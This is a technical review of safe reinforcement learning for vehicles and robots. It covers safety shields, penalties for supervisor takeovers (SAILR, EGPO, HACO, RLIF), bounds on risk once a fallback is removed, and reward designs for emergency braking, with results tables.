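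Training lasted 5,000 episodes. After the first 1,000, Carr and colleagues either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations in 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
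| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

The early protection did not prepare the agent for the shield's sudden removal. The shield prevented all violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations occurred in the other 4,000, a rate of 47%. The agent still benefited from starting with a shield, and by the end it had about half as many violations as an agent that never had one.

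Gradual removal worked far better. The agent occasionally experienced the consequences of a mistake, while the shield still prevented most others. This remaining protection partly explains the low number of violations during training, so the five violations after training are stronger evidence that gradual removal worked.

The agent kept learning after the shield was gone, so these results don't measure dependence in the same way as the earlier tests. They show that further training can remove most of the agent's dependence on the shield. A designer could use the same method for a car by fading out the emergency brake in simulation and reconnecting it before the car drives on a road. No one has tested whether this works as well in traffic as in a small grid.

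### A bound on the risk of driving alone

Wagener and colleagues prove that a policy can run safely without its fallback if it has learned well enough to avoid interventions. Their method, SAILR, treats an intervention as the end of the episode and assigns it a reward of −1.

SAILR's switching rule compares the policy's action with what the backup would do. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated probability of an eventual failure if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the backup $\mu$ then takes over. The backup intervenes if

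$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small tolerance. If a crash is 90% likely whatever the car does, the rule leaves the policy in control. A rule with a fixed limit on risk would keep intervening even though the backup could not help.

The bound compares the same policy with and without the fallback. Let $F_{\text{alone}}$ be its probability of failure when it drives alone, $F_{\text{fallback}}$ its probability of failure with the fallback on, and $P_{\text{trigger}}$ the probability that it ever proposes an action that would trigger an intervention. All three give less weight to events further in the future. Until the policy proposes such an action, the car drives identically with and without the fallback, so removing the fallback can only make a difference in drives that contain a trigger:

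$$F_{\text{alone}} \le F_{\text{fallback}} + P_{\text{trigger}}$$

For example, a policy that fails in 0.1% of drives with the fallback and triggers the fallback in 2% would fail in at most 2.1% of drives without it. The actual rate may be much lower, because some interventions are false alarms.

The penalty limits how often a well-trained policy triggers the fallback. Because SAILR's ordinary rewards are never negative, choosing an accepted action always scores higher than triggering an intervention. If the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in training, and the penalty has size $p$, then $P_{\text{trigger}}$ is at most $\varepsilon/p$. This gives Wagener and colleagues' result:

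$$F_{\text{alone}} \le F_{\text{fallback}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

The risk with the fallback on is also limited to the backup's estimated risk at the start plus $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ allows for errors in the risk estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of $\eta = 0.001$ can add as much as 10 percentage points to the risk.

The bound is useful only if training brings the policy's return close to the best possible. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns in SAILR can reach 100. If the penalty is 1 and the policy falls 1 point short of the best return, $\varepsilon/p$ equals 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a crash in every drive. Limiting the added risk to 1% would require a shortfall of at most 0.01 points. A penalty of 100 would allow a shortfall of 1 point for the same limit, but may slow training.

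An engineer rarely knows the best possible return, but can measure $P_{\text{trigger}}$ directly. The first trigger comes before any intervention, so its probability is the same with the fallback on or off, and the engineer can keep the fallback on during the test. If a policy completes 3,000 independent test drives without a trigger, the engineer can be 95% confident that it triggers the fallback in less than about 0.1% of drives under the same conditions.

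The limit of $\varepsilon/p$ also requires that the policy always has at least one acceptable action. Otherwise, the best policy may be one that collects extra rewards and then triggers an intervention. The policy can be left without an acceptable action when the fallback has a control that the policy lacks. In the left-turn system, for example, the fallback brakes once the car is too close to the conflict point, whatever throttle setting the policy proposes.

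The Snake results don't contradict the bound, because Könighofer and colleagues' penalty did not end the game and the bound is useful only for policies that rarely propose blocked moves. Wagener and colleagues report that in their simulated robotics tasks, SAILR produced policies that performed well and ran safely without interventions. It also had far fewer unsafe episodes during training than standard methods.

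### When the filter stays on

Dependence on the filter may not matter if the filter is never removed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) defend this view with a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They recommend training with the least restrictive filter available and keeping it in use afterwards.

The theorem concerns the largest set of states from which the system can remain safe forever. A perfect filter accepts every action that is certain to keep the system in this set, and replaces every other action with one that does. Suppose a policy's return in training with this filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Then the policy and filter together satisfy

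$$V_{\text{policy+filter}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon$$

where $V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the best return from state $s$ among all policies that never fail.

In the proof, the perfect filter leaves a safe policy unchanged, so it doesn't exclude any safe behaviour. With an unsafe policy, the system still executes only safe actions, so its return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best safe return, and no intervention penalty is needed to reach it.

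The result depends on several assumptions:

- The filter misses no dangerous action and raises no false alarms.
- Every training episode starts in a safe state.
- The system's behaviour and its rewards don't change over time, and the rewards have a limit.
- The same filter remains active after training.

An emergency brake doesn't meet the first assumption because it raises false alarms, as in the earlier lane change past a stopped van. The theorem also requires a failure probability of exactly zero, so no state on a busy motorway would count as safe unless the designer assumes limits on what other drivers do.

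The theorem also doesn't determine how much the policy relies on the filter. Because of action aliasing, a policy that leaves all the braking to a perfect filter can earn the same return as one that brakes by itself. An intervention penalty would favour the second policy, and with a perfect filter it wouldn't lower the best achievable driving return, because the policy can always propose the corrected action itself.

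Oh and colleagues tested their recommendation with a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. They tested two filters. One simulated the fallback after each proposed action and checked that the car could stop safely, while the other used a neural network to estimate safety.

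The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two comparison methods, which had no filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the comparison methods did with the same amount of training. These experiments support keeping a good filter, but they don't measure how the policies drive without it.

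### Filter failures and changed roads

Even a fallback that stays in the car can fail. Suppose it fails to respond once in every 10,000 times the car needs it. A policy that needs it every 10 km will crash about once every 100,000 km, while one that needs it every 1,000 km will crash about once every 10 million km. A shared fault can be worse, because if the policy and the fallback use the same camera and it doesn't detect a pedestrian, neither will react.

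The filter in *ShieldNN* occasionally failed. Ferlez and colleagues attribute the three collisions in filtered training to differences between the filter's simplified model and the simulated car. In tests with the filter on, only the policy trained without pedestrians hit anyone. It hit one pedestrian in 200 drives with the usual positions and one in 200 with shifted positions. Two collisions are too few to prove anything, but they fit the expectation that an imperfect filter fails more often when the policy needs it more often.

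The effect of a changed environment on the filter depends on what changes. Shifting the pedestrians made both policies trained with pedestrians less safe when the filter was off. With the filter on, the shift didn't change any policy's collision rate, because the filter used each pedestrian's measured position. Ferlez and colleagues also moved two policies to a new track and trained them for another 500 episodes. With the filter on, neither hit a pedestrian, and they completed 98% and 97% of the route.

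A change in how the car responds is more serious, because it makes the filter's predictions wrong. In the delivery-van scene, the fallback takes control 16.2 metres from the van, a distance that assumes braking at 7 m/s². If the road is wet and the tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car needs 24.5 metres to stop and hits the van at about 29 km/h. A policy that has learned to slow down from 40 metres away needs to brake at only 2.6 m/s², so it still stops in time.

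Changing the fallback can also cause problems. If engineers update an emergency brake to act earlier, a policy that relied on the old brake will stop further from each obstacle than it ever did in training, and may not have learned how to continue from there. A policy that rarely triggered the old brake is less likely to be affected, as long as its normal driving also avoids triggering the new one.

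## Takeovers by a human or an expert driver as the penalised event

A human safety driver can act as both the switching logic and the fallback. The driver watches the policy, takes over when its driving looks wrong, and later hands the car back. In a simulator, a trained network that already drives well can do the same job. A designer can penalise these takeovers like any other intervention, but the supervisor's judgement triggers them instead of a formula. Unlike an emergency brake, the supervisor can also complete the drive, so the policy has more to gain from leaving the driving to the supervisor.

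### Distance driven before the safety driver steps in

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) used takeovers to train a real car, a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, to stay in its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received images from one camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and chose the steering and a target speed of up to 10 km/h.

The reward at each step was the forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. There was no explicit penalty, so a takeover lowered the return only by cutting off later reward. Without discounting, the return would be the distance driven before the takeover. But the discount factor was 0.9, so at ten decisions per second a takeover lowers the return by at most the equivalent of one second of driving, or 2.8 metres at 10 km/h. That loss may be enough for slow lane keeping,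 where mistakes show quickly, but not for hazards several seconds ahead.

The best version first compressed the camera images with a second network. It trained for 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, and then drove the whole road without a takeover. The version that learned directly from the images trained for 35 episodes and still needed one takeover in the test. A car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers. These are the best results for each version, on one road.

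The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the policy, for example because someone else wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues therefore added an "undo" command that deletes the episode and restores the network to its earlier state. They also note that the reward provides less learning signal as takeovers become rare, and that it may lead the policy to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

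### A trained expert as the supervisor

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained network as the supervisor. Their method, EGPO, runs in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The expert takes over when it would have been unlikely to choose the policy's action itself:

$$\text{take over if } \mathcal{E}(a\mid s) < \eta$$

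Here $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ is the probability density that the expert assigns to the policy's action $a$, and $\eta$ is a threshold. If the expert's steering follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, then with $\eta = 0.05$ the switch accepts steering within about 0.3 of the expert's mean. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit would be about 0.07. Because the switch measures disagreement rather than danger, an expert with a very narrow distribution may override harmless actions.

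The training program stores the expert's actions during takeovers. The learning algorithm, a version of SAC, raises the estimated value of those actions and lowers the estimated value of the policy's own actions in the same states. The policy also earns ordinary rewards for making progress and reaching the destination.

EGPO does not use a fixed penalty for takeovers. The designer sets a limit $C$ on the number of steps under the expert's control, and training adjusts the penalty $\lambda$ to enforce it:

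$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\left(\sum_t \gamma^t \hat c_t - C\right)\right]$$

The variable $\hat c_t$ is 1 when the expert is in control and 0 otherwise. The penalty on takeovers rises while the number of steps under expert control exceeds a limit, and falls when the number drops below it. Peng and colleagues set the limit to 20 steps in episodes of up to 1,500.

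In tests without the expert on 50 scenes it had not seen in training, the policy reached its destination in 85% of drives, compared with 86% for the expert. Its average safety cost, which counts events such as collisions with vehicles and cones, was 0.56 per drive, compared with 1.26 for the expert. A version of SAC that adjusted a penalty on these events instead of on takeovers succeeded in 65% of drives, with a cost of 2.21. All results for trained policies are averages over five training runs.

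### A human at the wheel

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) used a human supervisor. In their method, HACO, the person takes over by pressing a paddle on a steering wheel, then demonstrates what the policy should do. The program records the state, the policy's proposed action, whether the person took over and, if so, the person's action.

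HACO uses no reward from the simulator. Instead, it learns a "proxy value" by raising the value of the human's actions and lowering that of the actions they replaced. Ordinary value updates then spread these preferences to other states. A separate charge discourages takeovers:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the policy's action $a_n$ and the human's action $a_h$. Suppose an action consists of a steering value and an acceleration value, each between −1 and 1, and neither the policy nor the human steers. If the policy proposes full throttle and the human brakes fully, the penalty is 2, the maximum. If the policy proposes braking at −0.2 and the human brakes at −1, the penalty is zero, because both actions point in the same direction. The formula therefore doesn't penalise a policy for braking far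 too weakly. The penalty applies only to the first step of a takeover.

HACO's training took 30,000 steps (about 50 minutes), and the human drove for 28% of them. The takeover rate fell gradually during training. In 50 new scenes without a human, the policy succeeded in 83% of drives with a safety cost of 0.79. SAC with a penalty for collisions did about as well, at 82% and 0.73, but needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with 30 for HACO.

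The results in CARLA were weaker. HACO and PPO both completed only 35% of test drives, though HACO reached that rate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for PPO, and with far fewer safety violations.

### What happens without the charge

Both research groups also trained a version of their policy without the takeover penalty. The table shows each policy's success rate and safety cost when it drove alone.

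| Version | EGPO | HACO |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85% / 0.56 | 83% / 0.79 |
| No charge for takeovers | 0% / 1.00 | 0% / 1.07 |
| Constant charge of 1 | not tested | 0% / 0.42 |
| Takeovers triggered by a distance rule | 57% / 0.91 | not tested |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | not tested | 40% / 0.87 |
| No reward from the simulator | 79% / 0.43 | same as full method |

Without the takeover penalty, both policies drove straight towards the edge of the road. During training, this made the supervisor take over, and the value estimates attributed the supervisor's good driving to the policy. Peng and colleagues report that takeovers became extremely frequent, but give no rate.

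These experiments compare policies trained with the same protection, with and without a penalty, which *ShieldNN* did not do. The loss is also larger than in *ShieldNN*, probably because an expert that can drive the whole route leaves nothing that the policy has to learn. The filter in *ShieldNN* only corrected the steering near pedestrians, so the policy still had to learn the rest of the task.

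The EGPO result comes from five training runs, but HACO's ablations were single runs with one person supervising. The two papers share their main authors, so their results are not independent.

With a constant penalty for takeovers, HACO's car never left its starting position. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers, which can cause correct actions to be penalised. EGPO also counts every takeover step equally, but its policy drove well. Unlike HACO, EGPO uses an expert that reacts immediately, allows takeovers up to a limit, and rewards progress. Any of these differences could explain why its car kept moving.

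The distance rule in EGPO's ablation triggered a takeover when the car came too close to another vehicle or the road edge. Its lower success rate suggests that an expert's judgement can be a better training signal than a simple rule, but Peng and colleagues did not test a more detailed rule such as RSS.

### Takeovers as the only reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, trained policies with takeovers as the only reward signal, without assuming that the supervisor drives well. The action just before a takeover receives −1 and every other action receives 0. They motivate this with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would learn to brake late, but one penalised for takeovers should learn to avoid such situations, because the penalty also lowers the value of the actions that led to them.

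The method relies on the assumption that people are more likely to take over when the policy acts badly. Luo and colleagues simulate such a supervisor with

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{sup}}) > Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{policy}}) + \delta \\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's judgement of how well an action will turn out, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Like SAILR's rule, this one compares the policy's action with the alternative, but it also allows for mistakes by the supervisor. With $\beta = 0.95$, the supervisor misses 5% of bad actions and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones.

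The formula separates judgement from skill, because a person may recognise bad driving without driving well. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-legged walker, where a score of 100 represents expert performance. The supervisor in these tests walked badly, with a score of about 20:

| How the supervisor decided when to take over | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Good judgement | 103 |
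| Medium judgement | 67 |
| Poor judgement | 34 |
| At random | 19 |

Luo and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a human supervisor, and after 20 minutes it could insert a peg with a 100% success rate. They did not test driving. On a road, their assumption about when the supervisor takes over must also cover unnecessary waiting. If the supervisor takes over only when there is danger, a parked car can avoid every penalty and earn the best possible return of zero.

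### Late, cautious and inconsistent supervisors

A rule checks an action before the car executes it, but a person usually reacts afterwards. Suppose the policy accelerates towards a queue, then corrects itself and starts braking 0.8 seconds later. If the supervisor takes one second to react, the penalty applies to the braking rather than the acceleration that prompted the takeover. HACO's cosine formula reduces this problem, because the penalty is close to zero if the human brakes too.

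Some takeovers are not caused by bad driving. For example, *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports road tests on the Las Vegas Strip in which the operator had to take over at construction zones and bus stops. In a test without a safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and only two takeovers were due to undesired behaviour. Penalising every takeover would have taught a policy to avoid places where its driving was fine. The "undo" command, or a label giving the reason for each takeover, would prevent this.

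Human supervisors can also make the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues report that their policies drove slowly and often yielded at intersections, because people usually rescued the car by slowing it down. The policy can learn a supervisor's personal habits too. In one scene, it could pass another vehicle on either side, but its proxy values were higher for the right, the side the human preferred. Each experiment had only one supervisor, so a habit like this is hard to distinguish from good driving.

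Results also depend on how often the supervisor takes over. HACO's success rate fell by about half when the human took over less often but drove for longer each time. EGPO's policies earned lower returns when trained with experts that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of drives. Peng and colleagues suspect that these experts took over too erratically to give a clear signal.

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on risk during training, based on two kinds of human error: taking an unsafe action and failing to stop one. However, their proof assumes that the policy's probability density never exceeds 1. A policy that concentrates its steering in a narrow range violates this assumption, so the result doesn't guarantee safety in general.

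### Driving research in 2025 and 2026

Recent driving methods still discourage takeovers, but not always with a separate penalty. H-DSAC, the method in *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combines a proxy value with an algorithm that learns the distribution of returns. It trains the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. Actions that force a takeover should therefore get a low value, however well the human drives afterwards. The printed update for overridden actions mistakenly uses +1 as its target, so anyone who copies it would reward the actions that people reject.

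Li, Wang and colleagues report safe and efficient learning in MetaDrive and on a real unmanned ground vehicle, extending the approach beyond the simulators used for EGPO and HACO. This supports learning from takeovers in general, but the two earlier ablations are still the clearest evidence that policies need a takeover penalty.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps explicit penalties for takeovers and safety violations. It also replays takeovers more often during training, which could help when they become rare. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) instead uses online behaviour cloning, in which the policy copies human actions. This avoids choosing a penalty but brings back the problem in Luo and colleagues' example of late braking.

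Other work tries to correct for unreliable supervisors. According to *ParkingWorld* (2026), the driving method SafeHIL-RL does this by sharing control between the human and the policy, with a model of the surrounding hazards. In robotics, *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples. *UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers most of the supervisor's work to a second learned agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a human as backup. For a car, such an agent could react faster and more consistently than a person, but its mistakes would then determine which actions the policy learns to avoid.

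## Rewards for a policy that does the emergency braking itself

Without a separate braking controller, there are no interventions to penalise, and the policy has to learn from the reward alone when and how hard to brake. Braking late risks a crash, while braking early or needlessly wastes time and can endanger the vehicles behind, so the designer has to decide how heavily to penalise each.

### A pedestrian who may cross

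In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained an early system of this kind with DQN. In their simulation, a car drives at 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian at the roadside. In half of the training episodes, the pedestrian steps out when the car is 1.5 to 4 seconds away, and in the rest, they stay at the roadside. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy chooses between no braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². Coming within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian counts as a collision.

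The reward contains only penalties:

$$r_t = -(\alpha x_t^2 + \beta)\,\Delta v_t - (\eta v_t^2 + \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}(\text{collision})$$

Here $x_t$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $\Delta v_t$ is the speed lost during the step and $v_t$ is the car's speed. The weights are $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$.

The first term penalizes early braking. A car at 48 km/h that brakes steadily from 20 metres away and stops 5 metres short loses about 3 points. The same stop made 40 metres earlier loses about 35. A collision loses more than 100, so the reward ranks these outcomes sensibly, as the checks by Knox and colleagues require. The policy scores best by waiting to see whether the pedestrian steps out, as long as it can still stop in time.

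Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty depend on speed so that the car would still slow down when it cannot avoid a crash. With these weights the effect is weak, because even at 60 km/h the speed adds less than 3 points to the fixed penalty of 100. In an unavoidable crash at about 15 m/s, slowing by another 1 m/s reduces the collision penalty by roughly 0.3 points. The penalty for braking is smaller than that only within about 14 metres of the pedestrian.

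Collisions became rare during training, so the policy seldom learned from them and its performance kept fluctuating. Chae and colleagues added a "trauma memory" that stores only collisions. Each update used 32 ordinary steps and 10 from this memory, and performance then stabilized after about 2,000 episodes. Replaying crashes this often can make the policy overestimate how likely they are, which would make it more cautious.

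In 10,000 test runs for each time-to-collision, the car hit nobody when the pedestrian stepped out 1.5 to 3.9 seconds before it would arrive. It collided in 0.7% of runs at 1.3 seconds, 18.9% at 1.1 seconds and 61.3% at 0.9 seconds. Chae and colleagues attribute these collisions to speeds at which even full braking could not have helped, but that explains only some of them. At 1.1 seconds, a car that instantly braked at 9.8 m/s² would stop before the 3-metre line from any speed between about 12 and 60 km/h. Most collisions at that interval must therefore come from delays in the simulated brakes or in the policy's decisions, and training had not covered intervals this short.

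The policy never stopped unnecessarily for a pedestrian who stayed at the roadside. It also avoided every collision at 20 to 60 km/h in simulated pedestrian tests from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme.

### Cruising and braking with a vehicle behind

The 2017 reward does not account for other traffic, so the penalty for a hard stop is the same whether the road behind is empty or a lorry is following closely. In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) trained one policy to handle both cruising and emergency braking with a vehicle ahead and another behind. The policy observes the two gaps and the speed and acceleration of all three vehicles, then sets the middle vehicle's acceleration. The learning algorithm is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy predecessor of TD3.

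The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} C_0 & \text{after a collision} \\ C_3 - \left(\dfrac{f_{\text{front}}}{g_{\text{front}}+C_1} + \dfrac{f_{\text{rear}}}{g_{\text{rear}}+C_2}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $g_{\text{front}}$ and $g_{\text{rear}}$ are the gaps beyond a desired minimum, $f_{\text{front}}$ and $f_{\text{rear}}$ are their weights, and $C_0$ is a large negative number such as −3,000. The other constants set the baseline reward and prevent division by zero. A collision also ends the episode. In a simpler version with a fixed reward per step, a drive without a crash earned 22,500 points, so an early crash forfeited far more than the stated penalty.

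With equal weights, the reward is highest when the car sits midway between its neighbours. More generally, the best ratio of the gaps is the square root of the ratio of their weights. For example, if the front gap has four times the weight of the rear one and the gaps total 30 metres, counting the constants as part of them, the best split is 20 metres ahead and 10 behind. The paper's final formula inverts this ratio, so it would give the less important gap more room. The training program does not use that formula, so the mistake shouldn't affect the results, but it would mislead anyone who used it to set the weights.

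The baseline was a fixed rule that brakes at 7.5 m/s² when time-to-collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 1.4 seconds. Chen and colleagues varied how hard the front and rear vehicles braked, from 0 to 7.5 m/s², and ran each of the 400 combinations 100 times. They counted only combinations that left enough room for the middle car, and treated a gap below 2 metres as a collision. The learned policy avoided a collision in 99% of these cases, compared with 36.77% for the fixed rule.

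Much of this difference may come from observing the rear vehicle rather than from learning. The fixed rule does not observe that vehicle and can only brake at full strength, so it cannot brake more gently to give a lorry behind more room. A hand-written rule that used the gaps both ahead and behind would be a fairer baseline, but Chen and colleagues don't test one.

In one test, a lorry cut in behind the car just as the vehicle ahead started to brake. The learned policy first accelerated away from the lorry, then braked harder and stopped without touching either vehicle. Chen and colleagues point out that the policy has no obvious braking threshold and that human drivers would find this response counterintuitive. The reward has no comfort term, and they do not report how the ride would feel.

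### Total harm in a line of vehicles

In very tight traffic, a collision may be unavoidable, and braking can then only affect how severe it is and who is hit. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) studies three vehicles in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can and warns the others by radio, and the third brakes as hard as it can once the warning arrives. The learned policy controls only the middle vehicle and tries to minimise the harm to all three.

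If a vehicle runs into the one ahead with a speed difference of $\Delta v$, the harm to each is

$$H_{\text{front}} = \frac{m_{\text{rear}}}{m_{\text{front}}+m_{\text{rear}}}\Delta v^2 \qquad H_{\text{rear}} = \frac{m_{\text{front}}}{m_{\text{front}}+m_{\text{rear}}}\Delta v^2$$

where $m$ is mass. The lighter vehicle suffers more. If a 4.5-tonne lorry hits a 1.5-tonne car with a speed difference of 4 m/s, the harm is 12 to the car and 4 to the lorry. The sum is always $\Delta v^2$, so the total for one impact doesn't depend on the masses. Two impacts at 3 m/s add up to 18 and one at 5 m/s to 25, which means that the policy can reduce harm by accepting a second, milder collision.

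The reward has four parts:

- **Severity.** Each collision incurs a penalty proportional to $\Delta v^2$.
- **Risk.** The penalty grows as time-to-collision or distance shrinks, both ahead and behind.
- **Smoothness.** The policy loses the square of the rate at which its acceleration changes.
- **Safe ending.** An episode without a collision earns a fixed bonus.

The risk term used in the software probably differs from the printed one. In the printed formula, a widening gap gives a negative time-to-collision, which results in a larger penalty than an imminent crash.

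Wang and colleagues compared the learned braking policy with one that always brakes as hard as possible and one that calculates the constant deceleration that minimises total harm. They also built a hybrid, which simulates the learned policy to the end of the stop, compares its predicted harm with that of the best constant deceleration, and uses whichever has the lower predicted harm. The hybrid is a switching rule with a calculated brake as the fallback, but the reward does not penalise the policy when the fallback is used.

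The table shows results for 10,000 random situations with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

| Middle vehicle | Situations with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid, policy trained with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid, policy trained with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Maximum braking does badly because the middle vehicle brakes sooner and harder than the one behind, which then runs into it. Unlike the calculated brake, the learned policies can also vary their braking during the stop. In one situation, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking fully, whereas the SAC policy, trained on the same reward, slowed down almost throughout.

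A further test used a PPO policy from an unfinished training run. By itself, the policy collided in 74.7% of 5,000 deliberately extreme situations, compared with 85.3% for the best constant deceleration, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.9. The hybrid collided in 59.9% of the situations, with an average harm of 7.4. Wang and colleagues describe the hybrid as provably safe, but its comparison only ensures that the chosen plan has no more predicted harm than the calculated one.

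### Logical rules for a hidden crossing

A crosswalk behind a parked van calls for caution even when no pedestrian is visible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward for such scenes that scores recorded driving, so that a policy can learn from a fixed dataset. The reward calculation adds up three risk factors from the camera image: a pedestrian on the road, a crosswalk partly hidden by traffic, and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. It then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The reward counts only speed when this number is below 0.75 and only safety when it is above. A small change in the image can therefore switch what the policy is rewarded for.

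Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, replaced this switch with gradual weights:

$$R = w_{\text{saf}}\, g_{\text{saf}} + w_{\text{eff}}\, g_{\text{eff}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

The safety term $g_{\text{saf}}$ penalises the squared speed divided by the distance to the pedestrian, and adds a fixed penalty for a collision. A stationary car receives no penalty from this term, however close the pedestrian is. The efficiency term $g_{\text{eff}}$ is proportional to speed, and $g_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises the square of the change in speed from one step to the next.

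Six rules determine the two weights:

| | Safety counts more if | Efficiency counts more if |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | a pedestrian is on the road straight ahead | there is no crossing and the lane is empty |
| Subtle rule | a pedestrian is on the crossing | the car is approaching a clear crossing |
| Subtle rule | a vehicle hides part of the crossing | the car is at a clear crossing |

Each rule has a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the average of the confidences that the image analysis assigns to the rule's conditions. If it assigns 1 to the car being a vehicle, 0.9 to a pedestrian being present and 0.8 to the pedestrian being on the crossing, the rule's confidence is 0.9. The safety weight is the average of the three safety rules' confidences, each multiplied by that rule's importance. If all three rules are equally important and only this one applies, the weight is 0.3.

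The policy learned with PPO in CARLA and controlled throttle and brake using a single camera. The pedestrian at the crossing either appeared briefly before disappearing behind a vehicle or stayed hidden until stepping out. The number of pedestrians ranged from 10 to 50, and in the densest setting 40% of them crossed unexpectedly.

### Removing rules from the reward

For the ablation, Asodia and colleagues removed the subtle safety rules, the subtle efficiency rules, or both. They also tested the 2025 risk-factor reward. Each cell in the table gives the collision rate, the timeout rate and the average stopping distance over 100 drives. Stopping distance seems to mean the gap left in front of the pedestrian, since Asodia and colleagues treat a larger value as better.

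| Reward | View of crossing | 10 pedestrians | 25 pedestrians | 50 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | partly blocked | 1% / 0% / 3.15 m | 3% / 0% / 3.67 m | 3% / 0% / 3.99 m |
| | fully blocked | 1% / 0% / 4.15 m | 5% / 0% / 4.06 m | 5% / 0% / 4.11 m |
| No subtle safety rules | partly blocked | 91% / 0% / 0.85 m | 97% / 0% / 1.17 m | 98% / 0% / 1.28 m |
| | fully blocked | 89% / 0% / 1.04 m | 95% / 0% / 1.27 m | 97% / 0% / 1.06 m |
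| No subtle efficiency rules | partly blocked | 8% / 19% / 5.94 m | 3% / 12% / 5.89 m | 6% / 3% / 5.99 m |
| | fully blocked | 2% / 7% / 6.14 m | 3% / 0% / 6.02 m | 4% / 27% / 6.36 m |
| No subtle rules at all | partly blocked | 6% / 0% / 3.51 m | 12% / 0% / 3.84 m | 21% / 0% / 3.21 m |
| | fully blocked | 9% / 0% / 4.12 m | 10% / 1% / 3.93 m | 12% / 0% / 2.06 m |
| Risk factors (2025) | partly blocked | 2% / 0% / 3.83 m | 5% / 0% / 3.96 m | 9% / 0% / 3.89 m |
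| | fully blocked | 3% / 0% / 4.01 m | 5% / 0% / 4.12 m | 11% / 0% / 4.21 m |

Without the subtle safety rules, the car drove aggressively, braked late and crashed in nearly every drive. It stopped about 6 metres short when the subtle efficiency rules were removed, and sometimes timed out before reaching its goal. Asodia and colleagues link these timeouts to dense traffic, but their figures support this only for the fully blocked view. With a partly blocked view, timeouts fell from 19% to 3% as traffic increased. The highest timeout rate, 27%, also looks like a misprint, because the outcomes in that test add up to 110%, and a rate of 17% would bring them to 100%.

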